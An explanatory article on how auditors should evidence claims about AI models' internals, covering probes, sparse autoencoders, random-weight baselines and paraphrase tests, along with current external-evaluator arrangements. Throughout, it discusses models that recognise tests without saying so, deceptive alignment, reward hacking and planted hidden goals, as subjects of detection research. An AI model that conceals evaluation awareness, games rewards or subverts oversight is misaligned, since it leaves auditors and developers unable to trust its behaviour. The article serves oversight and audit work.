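# Evidence standards for interpretability claims in AI audit reports

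## Interpretability claims in AI audits

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. In an AI audit, people examine a model, or the company that builds it, and report on the risks they find. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, outside auditors of the most advanced models have mostly worked through external interfaces, giving the model questions or tasks and recording what it does. Some audit reports now also include interpretability claims, which are claims about what a model's internals represent or do rather than what it outputs. Such a claim might be that a model recognised it was being tested but didn't say so, or that one internal component drives a bad behaviour.

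Auditors want interpretability claims because behaviour can mislead. A model may pass a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Nobody therefore has a known correct answer against which to check a claim about the model's internals.

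### Looking inside a model

Suppose an auditor places a model in a fictional office, where it finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. The model declines to use it. The auditor wants to know whether the model declined because it identified the scenario as a test.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. This list is a vector, x, called an activation. A person can't tell what an activation represents by looking at the raw numbers.

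A feature is a direction or unit in the space of activations that someone says stands for a concept. If v is a direction of length one and x is the activation vector at a token, the feature's strength on that token is the dot product v·x. In the office case, the auditor has found a direction in the model's activations whose strength jumps when the scenario begins and stays near zero on recipes and tax questions. The label "this is a test" is the auditor's interpretation of that direction.

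Auditors often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Training penalises errors in the rewriting and, in the usual design, the use of many features at once. It does not involve labels. A person or another language model adds those afterwards by reading the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposing a phrase that fits them. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

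With a probe, the auditor starts with a label, such as "test", and looks for a matching signal in the model's activations. The auditor collects some prompts from tests and some from ordinary use, records the activations for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is commonly p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, w and b are set by training, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. Whether that information is about being a test or about some other difference between the groups depends on how the auditor chose the prompts.

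An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one at the AI company Anthropic together with a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation closely. In the office case, the description might read "this looks like a constructed safety scenario". The researchers note that the training gives no explicit incentive for the descriptions to be faithful, but they found that the descriptions grew more informative over training in three of Anthropic's Claude models.

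A circuit is a larger object, a set of components and connections claimed to carry out a behaviour. The auditor might propose that some early components detect the staged details of the office and activate the "test" feature, which causes later components to make blackmail less likely.

To find out what a feature does, the auditor has to change something while the model runs, rather than only observe it. In activation patching, the auditor replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. Suppose the model commits blackmail in 2% of runs of the original scenario, and in 12% of runs once the auditor has edited out the details that make it look staged. The auditor then runs the original scenario again, replacing the activation at one chosen place with its counterpart from the edited version, and the blackmail rate is 7%.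 The patch has raised the rate by 5 of the 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the patch reproduces the whole difference.

Ablation removes a component or direction so that the auditor can measure the effect of losing it. Ablating a direction v of length one changes the activation x to x − (v·x)v. Steering adds a vector to the activation, giving x + αv, where the auditor chooses the strength α. If the auditor's account of the office case is right, ablating the "test" feature should make blackmail more common, and steering along it should make blackmail less common.

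### Five different claims

About this one feature the auditor could report at least five things. They sound alike, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the office case | Evidence it needs | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activations carry the information that this is a test | A probe recovers the property on new inputs, and does clearly better than the same probe on a control with nothing to find | The probe relies on a shortcut, something in the data that goes along with tests |
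| Label | This feature stands for "this is a test" | The feature is strong on tests of many kinds and silent on look-alikes | The feature tracks something narrower, broader or merely nearby |
| Use | The model declined because of this feature | Changing the feature changes the behaviour, by the route the unmodified model takes | The model ignores the feature, or the intervention opens a route the model does not normally take |
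| Prediction | When this feature is strong, the model behaves better | Error rates on fresh cases that resemble the cases of interest | The relation breaks on those cases |
| Absence | The model did not take this for a test | The same search finds the property in models that have it | The property sits where the search cannot find it |

Presence is the easiest of these to establish and the easiest to overinterpret. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Sentence length was among the properties they looked for, but a probe that recovers it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues still caution their field to consider what conclusions the mere presence of information can support.

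A feature labeled "this is a test" can be mislabeled even if the model's activations contain enough information to separate tests from ordinary use. Staged scenarios tend to share invented company names and suspiciously convenient evidence, so a feature that represents fiction would be strong on nearly all of them. If an audit labels that feature "this is a test", readers will wrongly expect it to respond to a test that does not look like fiction. Ablation may not expose the error, because if the model behaves differently in fiction, removing a fiction feature will also change its behavior in staged scenarios.

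A claim about prediction doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns models that earn their reward by exploiting the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes that detect it. Error rates on new cases can settle whether the probes predict the behaviour. The title's claim that models "know" is much stronger, and the probes could work just as well if the signal tracked some trait of tasks that invite cheating. A company that only wants to detect reward hacking doesn't need to rule out that possibility, but an auditor does before writing that the model cheated knowingly.

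The strength of an absence claim depends on how good the search was, and auditors can estimate how often their method misses a hidden behaviour. Suppose they test it on ten models in which colleagues have planted such a behaviour, and it finds all ten. If the method misses a share m of such behaviours, the chance of ten successes is (1 − m)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until m reaches about 26%. A perfect score on ten models is therefore compatible with a method that misses one hidden behaviour in four. By the same test, auditors would need 59 successes without a miss to bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 5%. These bounds apply only to behaviours that resemble the planted ones.

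Published findings often combine several of these claims in one sentence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer in the company's audit and reported cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. Anyone with the transcript can check whether the model said so. The statement that the model believed it was being evaluated combines a presence claim and a label claim, and a reader who concludes that the model behaved better because of the belief has added a use claim. The researchers corroborated their cases with other interpretability techniques and with variations of the prompt. Such agreement is most convincing when the methods do not share a weakness. If a verbalizer and a probe both respond to invented company names, they will agree and both be wrong.

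### Who writes the reports

Developers write most of them. A developer usually publishes a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through. System cards can also include outside findings. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the organisation's assessment of strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (a model covertly working against its developers in pursuit of unintended goals), which it contributed to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

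In autumn 2026, companies began giving external evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

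Redaction can prevent readers from checking the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not interpretability. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If auditors published an interpretability claim on the same terms, readers might get the conclusion without the prompts, activations or baselines behind it. They would then have to rely on the auditors' word about which tests the claim had passed.

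OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Only Goodfire's remit centres on model internals. According to the announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers who will analyse internals with the company's own platform, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and it means the assessor most likely to produce interpretability claims is also the one whose work is aimed least at the public.

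The other three look mainly at behaviour, training and monitoring:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, they will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether evaluations can elicit subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question comes closest to model internals, although an answer could rest on the model's written reasoning alone.
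- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms: access to a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, no payment from OpenAI, and no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

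Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

These arrangements stem from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as part of keeping that pledge. GovAI recommends going further, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least quarterly.

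More audits will not help much if nobody can say what would show a finding to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science, since companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around such claims, which the developer would state and the evaluator would try to verify or falsify. Whether or not audits take this form, someone has to decide which tests a claim about model internals must pass.

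### What mistakes cost

Any such test can pass a false claim (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). Suppose auditors generate 200 candidate claims about a model, of which 10 are true. A lenient test that passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones lets through 9 true claims and 19 false ones, so about a third of the reported findings are right. A stricter test that passes 60% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones lets through 6 true claims and about 2 false ones. About three quarters of the reported findings are then right, but the report omits three true findings that the lenient test would have included.

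Which test is better depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose the reader must approve or hold a release, and the report contains an alarming claim, such as that the model has a hidden goal. If the reader accepts a false claim, the company loses time and may retrain the model to remove something that was never there. If the reader dismisses a true claim, the company releases a flawed model to the public. Let p be the probability of the flaw, D the harm from a needless delay, and H the harm from releasing a flawed model. Holding the release is better when p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p > D / (D + H). If a harmful release is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 1 in 21, a little under 5%. With that threshold, even the lenient test's findings justify a pause while someone checks them.

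A reassuring claim needs stronger evidence than an alarming one. The same reader should release the model only if the chance of the flaw is below 5%, so the claim that the model has no hidden goal must be more than 95% credible to justify release by itself. A single standard of proof for all interpretability claims would be too strict for claims that a model has a flaw or too loose for claims that it doesn't.

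A claim that the model suspected a test mainly affects how far the reader trusts other evidence, so it fits neither description. A reader who wrongly accepts the claim discards sound behavioural results, and one who wrongly rejects it relies on tests that the model recognised as tests.

### Claims known to be false

To measure how often a test passes false claims, evaluators need claims that are certainly false. Here, a "known false claim" means an interpretability claim that is precise enough to be wrong and has been shown to be false without relying on the test being evaluated. Relying on that test would be circular. If a paraphrase test is the only reason to call a claim false, evaluators can't use that claim to show that paraphrase tests work.

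Researchers can mark other people's findings about a model's hidden behaviour right or wrong if they deliberately trained the model to have that behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind, in which automated agents had to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents equipped with the verbalizer did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. However, the builders of a model organism know only what they trained it to do, not which directions in its activations carry the behaviour, so they can refute "this model's hidden goal is X" much more easily than "this feature drives the goal". A model organism may also have quirks that nobody planted, and claims about those are unverified.

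A random baseline produces false claims with less work. The researcher runs the same method where there is nothing to find, for example on an untrained model or on data with scrambled labels. If the method still yields a feature with a convincing label such as "this is a test", the claim that the model learned this concept is false, because the model learned nothing. Even an untrained network passes along information about its input, so a claim that the network contains this information may be true. Claims that the network learned a concept or uses it for some purpose are false.

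The remaining way to learn that a claim is false is through later research. Researchers publish an explanation that passes the usual checks, and subsequent work shows that the model does not work that way. Such an explanation is called an interpretability illusion. Refuting a claim requires showing what the model does instead, preferably on the same model and inputs. Criticism without that evidence only puts the claim in doubt. Barez and colleagues describe a long, unresolved argument of this kind over whether attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each earlier token, suffice to explain what a model does.

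Refuted claims are the most realistic of the three, since competent people once believed them. But they are a skewed sample, because somebody had to find each claim interesting enough to re-examine and have a method that could expose it. The sample omits illusions that no current method can detect, so a test's score on refuted claims probably overstates how well it detects false claims in general.

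## Comparison with random models and scrambled labels

An auditor who finds a feature that seems to detect tests can compare it with a random baseline by repeating the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, or on prompts with shuffled labels. If the repeat produces an equally convincing feature, the original finding is not evidence that the model learned to recognise tests. A result supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a method produces a feature with a plausible label in 80% of trained models and 80% of random ones, finding such a feature does not support the claim that the model learned what the label describes.

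Researchers have scrambled several different things, and a match means something different in each case:

| What the researcher scrambles | What stays intact | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The architecture, the input and the method | The result does not depend on what the model learned |
| Part of the interpretation tool, such as an SAE's directions | The trained model | The result does not depend on what that part of the tool learned |
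| The labels for training a probe | The trained model and its activations | The probe can produce the result by memorising |
| The labels for training the model itself | The inputs and the architecture | The result does not depend on how inputs relate to their true labels |

An auditor who writes that a finding "beat a random baseline" therefore has to say which one.

### Saliency maps

The idea entered interpretability through image recognition. A saliency map highlights the pixels on which an image classifier supposedly relied. People tended to judge these maps by eye, so a map for a photo of a bird looked right if it highlighted the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps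 after each step. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing the same maps even when no trained weights were left. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images and did no better than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool with no trained model, produces very similar images. Because objects have edges, people can easily mistake a map of the edges for a map of what the classifier relied on.

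Whether a method passes can depend on how one measures similarity. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) no longer matched the original. The result can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test. In an ordinary photo, the object that matters often has most of the edges too, which makes it hard to tell a good map from an edge map.

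### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a different worry. A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer off the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with made-up tasks. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, out of 45 possible tags. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be tag 17. A probe can do well on this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

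selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because the network did nearly as well on the control task, which the experimenters had invented. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

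Comparisons with random labels and random weights can lead to opposite conclusions. On the real labels, a linear probe scored 96.6% using ELMo's second layer and 96.3% using an untrained network that received the same word vectors. That comparison suggests the trained layer adds almost nothing. But the probe's accuracy on random labels was about 65% with the trained layer and 76% with the untrained network, so word identities were harder to read from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have used something ELMo had computed to match the untrained network's accuracy on the real labels. If they are right, an auditor who used only the random-weights baseline would have rejected a true claim.

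Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is close to trivial and unlike language, since a word's tag never depends on its context. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters switched to a random model. This would not have happened if control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so comparing it between two models needs care.

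High selectivity on a control task can come from a shortcut, so it is too weak a basis for an audit to conclude that the activations encode the property. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes and take high selectivity to indicate that the property is encoded. Suppose a probe separates staged office scenarios from real ones by picking up invented company names. It will do well on the true labels and badly on scrambled ones, so its selectivity will be high. Scrambling breaks the link between the activations and everything that goes along with the label, including the company names.

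The control also has to give the probe something to memorise. If every prompt in an audit is unique, a probe trained on shuffled labels will score about 50% on new prompts almost automatically. If the auditor generated the prompts from templates, a better control gives each template a random label that all its prompts share. If the probe then does well on new prompts from the same templates, it can recognise templates, and its accuracy on the true labels may come from that. Researchers use the same kind of control for interventions by steering along a direction fitted to scrambled labels.

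### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the random-weights test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the normal model and on four altered versions:

- **Fully re-randomised:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace.
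- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before any training.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of each token every time it occurs, so that the same word never has the same input twice.

They then had a language model describe each feature and scored the descriptions automatically. The language model was given a description and new passages with some tokens marked, and had to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

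In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped. Only the noise control fell to near chance. The scoring can therefore detect a lack of structure, but a model can score well just by having a consistent vector for each token. One feature from a fully re-randomised model was active on the token "Stark", in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Its automatic description was about people or entities with authority over something, so an audit that repeated it would make a false claim about a model that had learned nothing.

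Trained and random models did differ in other ways. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its strongest passages. A feature active only on "Stark" has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described. The gap in the ordinary scores was also wider in the smallest models. The researchers cite earlier work in which one-layer language models and models of chess did clearly better than their random counterparts. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score does not show that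 they have found something learned.

### Structure that comes from the input

There is a good reply on behalf of SAEs. A random network still transmits its input, and text has plenty of structure. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of underlying features, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the features' directions, z lists their strengths (mostly zero) and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

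Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may recover them. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may even add to it. They did not determine which effect dominates in language models.

On this view, the "Stark" feature is real, and only its description as being about authority is wrong. The reply answers the objection that the method invents structure, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to say that a model recognised a test, because recognition has to be something the model learned to do. If a probe tells staged prompts from real ones 85% of the time in a copy of the model with random weights and 90% in the trained model, most of the result comes from the wording of the prompts.

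Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysts had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" to mean a case where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They argue that an interpretability finding is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report its uncertainty and state which alternative they have ruled out.

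Their test runs the method on the real model and on B random ones. Let T be the score of interest, such as a probe's accuracy, and let k be the number of random models that score at least as high as the real one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random models reaches the real score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01; if seven do, it is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random models are enough to get below the conventional 0.05, provided none of them reaches the real score.

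They applied it to three probing experiments with 100 random models each. In the first, probes tried to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random models. For the location of places, the vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before any further processing. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

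These results are compatible with most of BERT's layers containing information about parts of speech. Méloux and colleagues point out that much of this information is available from the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers. They consider the trained model's improvement over the random one the quantity of interest. That seems right for claims about learning, although, as with ELMo, a trained model can match a random network's accuracy in a different way.

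### Random parts inside the tool

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and questioned the SAE. They began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 features, about 20 active at a time, to see whether the features would line up with the true directions. The usual measure of success for an SAE is the explained variance,

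1 − (mean squared error of the rewriting) / (variance of the activations),

which is 1 for a perfect rewriting and 0 for one no better than always giving the average.

When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a similar design, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. This matters a lot for claims that a feature is absent, because a feature tied to a rarely used hidden behaviour is the kind these SAEs missed.

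Nobody knows the true features of real activations, which here came mainly from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so the researchers instead trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random directions throughout training. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps random encoder weights and learns only the decoder's directions and the thresholds above which features count as active. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

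The best frozen versions came close to fully trained SAEs on three standard measures:

- **Interpretability**, the accuracy with which a language model predicts from a feature's description where it will be active: 0.87 against 0.90.
- **Sparse probing**, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment: 0.69 against 0.72.
- **Causal editing**, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there: 0.73 against 0.72.

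These figures take the best frozen version on each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. Korznikov and colleagues give the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 features active at a time:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
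| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper slightly overstates its result when it describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction, a direction at the limit of the constraint is 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r that training can set freely. Training thus controls up to 36% of the squared length, as well as the whole encoder. However, when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves under 10% to training, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. A dictionary of nearly random directions can therefore reach scores that many people would accept as a sign of real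 features. The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### From methods to single claims

Because average interpretability scores failed the random baseline in these experiments, an auditor can't support a claim by citing an SAE's high average score. The claim may still be true, since a mean of 0.87 against 0.90 doesn't show whether one particular feature, out of tens of thousands, represents "this is a test".

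An auditor who makes a claim about a single feature has to include the search that found it in the comparison. Suppose the auditor has 16 prompts, eight staged and eight ordinary, and searches an SAE with 73,728 features, the size used on Gemma, for one that is active on exactly the staged prompts. If every feature were active on each prompt with probability one half, independently, each would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of a perfect fit, and the auditor should expect about 1.1 perfect features by chance. With 32 prompts, the expected number drops to about 0.00002. Real features are active less often and overlap with one another, so a safer test is to scramble the labels, repeat the whole search many times and compare the best feature from each run with the one in the report.

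A feature that passes this test may still have the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues call their test a low bar for this reason, and illustrate the problem with a tiny network. An input X switches on two components, A and B, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B, so comparing outputs with a random network's gives no reason to prefer the true account, which includes both. An intervention does give a reason, because if the auditor forces A on while X is off, the output switches on, which the circuit with only B fails to predict.

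A wrong label can pass these comparisons in the same way. Suppose the "test" feature in the office case tracks fiction. The model learned about fiction from its training data, so a random copy would have no such feature, and scrambled labels would not produce one as good. The feature would therefore beat every baseline described here, even though the label "this is a test" is false.

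## Survival under paraphrase and changed data

An auditor can further check the label "this is a test" by changing the input. If the label is right, the feature should stay strong when the auditor rewords a test scenario and weaken when the auditor turns it into ordinary work. Paraphrase invariance combines these two requirements: the signal should change less between rewordings that keep the claimed property than between inputs that differ in it.

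### A simple score

Let s(x) be the strength of the signal on input x. For each x with the property, the auditor writes a paraphrase x′ that keeps the property and a counterpart x* that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. Then

W = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|

B = average of |s(x) − s(x*)|

score = 1 − W / B.

A score of 1 means rewording makes no difference. At 0, rewording moves the signal as much as removing the property does, and below 0 it moves the signal more. If B is close to zero, the signal barely responds to the property, and the auditor should report that instead of a score. Without B in the formula, a signal stuck at one value would get a perfect score.

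Here is the "test" feature on four invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Original | Paraphrase | Ordinary-work version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The paraphrases change the signal by 1, 0, 3 and 0, so W = 1. Removing the property changes it by 6, 4, 5 and 5, so B = 5, and the score is 0.8. If the paraphrases of scenarios 1 and 3 had instead reduced the signal to 1 and 2, W would be 3.5 and the score 0.3. That score still satisfies the definition even though the feature fails half of the tests, so an auditor should also report how often the signal survives.

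Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this second kind for SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. It has no counterpart to B, so a feature that is always active scores 1. A feature that activated at random on a share q of all texts would score q, so q is the natural baseline.

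The claim determines which paraphrases are a fair test. If an auditor says that a feature stands for the concept of a medical practitioner, the feature should still activate when "doctor" is changed to "physician". If the auditor says that it stands for the word "doctor", it need not activate on "physician", and doing so would be a reason to doubt the label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, state the general rule that a control must preserve whatever the claim treats as invariant. A feature for the past tense, for example, should still activate when the verb changes, but not when the tense changes. The auditor has to decide which changes the feature should survive before running the test, because otherwise almost any failure can be excused afterwards by narrowing the label.

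The rewrites need checking too. In one experiment from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's Gemini rewrote documents to target one labelled SAE feature at a time. For a feature labelled as introductory phrases, the rewrites changed the target by 0.09 on average, on a scale where 1 is complete removal, and changed the other active features by 0.26. For a feature labelled as the full stop at the end of a sentence, they changed the target by 0.35 and the other features by 0.11. Counterparts like those for the first feature would give a small B and a poor score, and the auditor could not tell whether the label was wrong or the rewrites had failed to remove what it describes.

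### Four kinds of change

Researchers run several tests under the name of robustness. Take the claim that some direction represents whether a statement is true:

| What changes | Example | What the signal should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The earth travels around the sun" for "The earth orbits the sun" | Stay the same |
| Language or polarity | The same statement in French, or with "not" added | Stay the same in French, reverse with "not" |
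| Format | A question and its answer in place of a statement | Stay the same |
| Corpus | Sentences from novels in place of encyclopedia entries | Separate true from false equally well |

Negation differs from the other changes because it keeps nearly all the words but reverses the property. Format is easy to overlook, and it particularly affects probes for evaluation awareness because benchmark questions tend to look alike. An auditor can also paraphrase a verbalizer's description instead of the model's input, but this tests the description.

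Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, advise auditors to stress-test explanations with counterfactual inputs and held-out data. This advice is sound but leaves open which kind of change to try, and some claims that survived one kind have failed under another.

### A neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons (single coordinates of the activation vector) in BERT's final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a given neuron most strongly.

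The label that seemed to fit neuron 221 depended on which texts were examined. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have published a confident label without seeing that the others suggested different ones.

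To see how common this was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were the ones that activated a direction most strongly or were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron and in 14% of the randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

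The explanation is mostly geometric. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences that lie close together there tend to resemble one another. The sentences that activate most strongly along almost any direction will therefore often be neighbours with a common theme, and a different corpus will have different neighbours. The researchers also attribute the result partly to the annotators, some of whom saw patterns far more readily than others.

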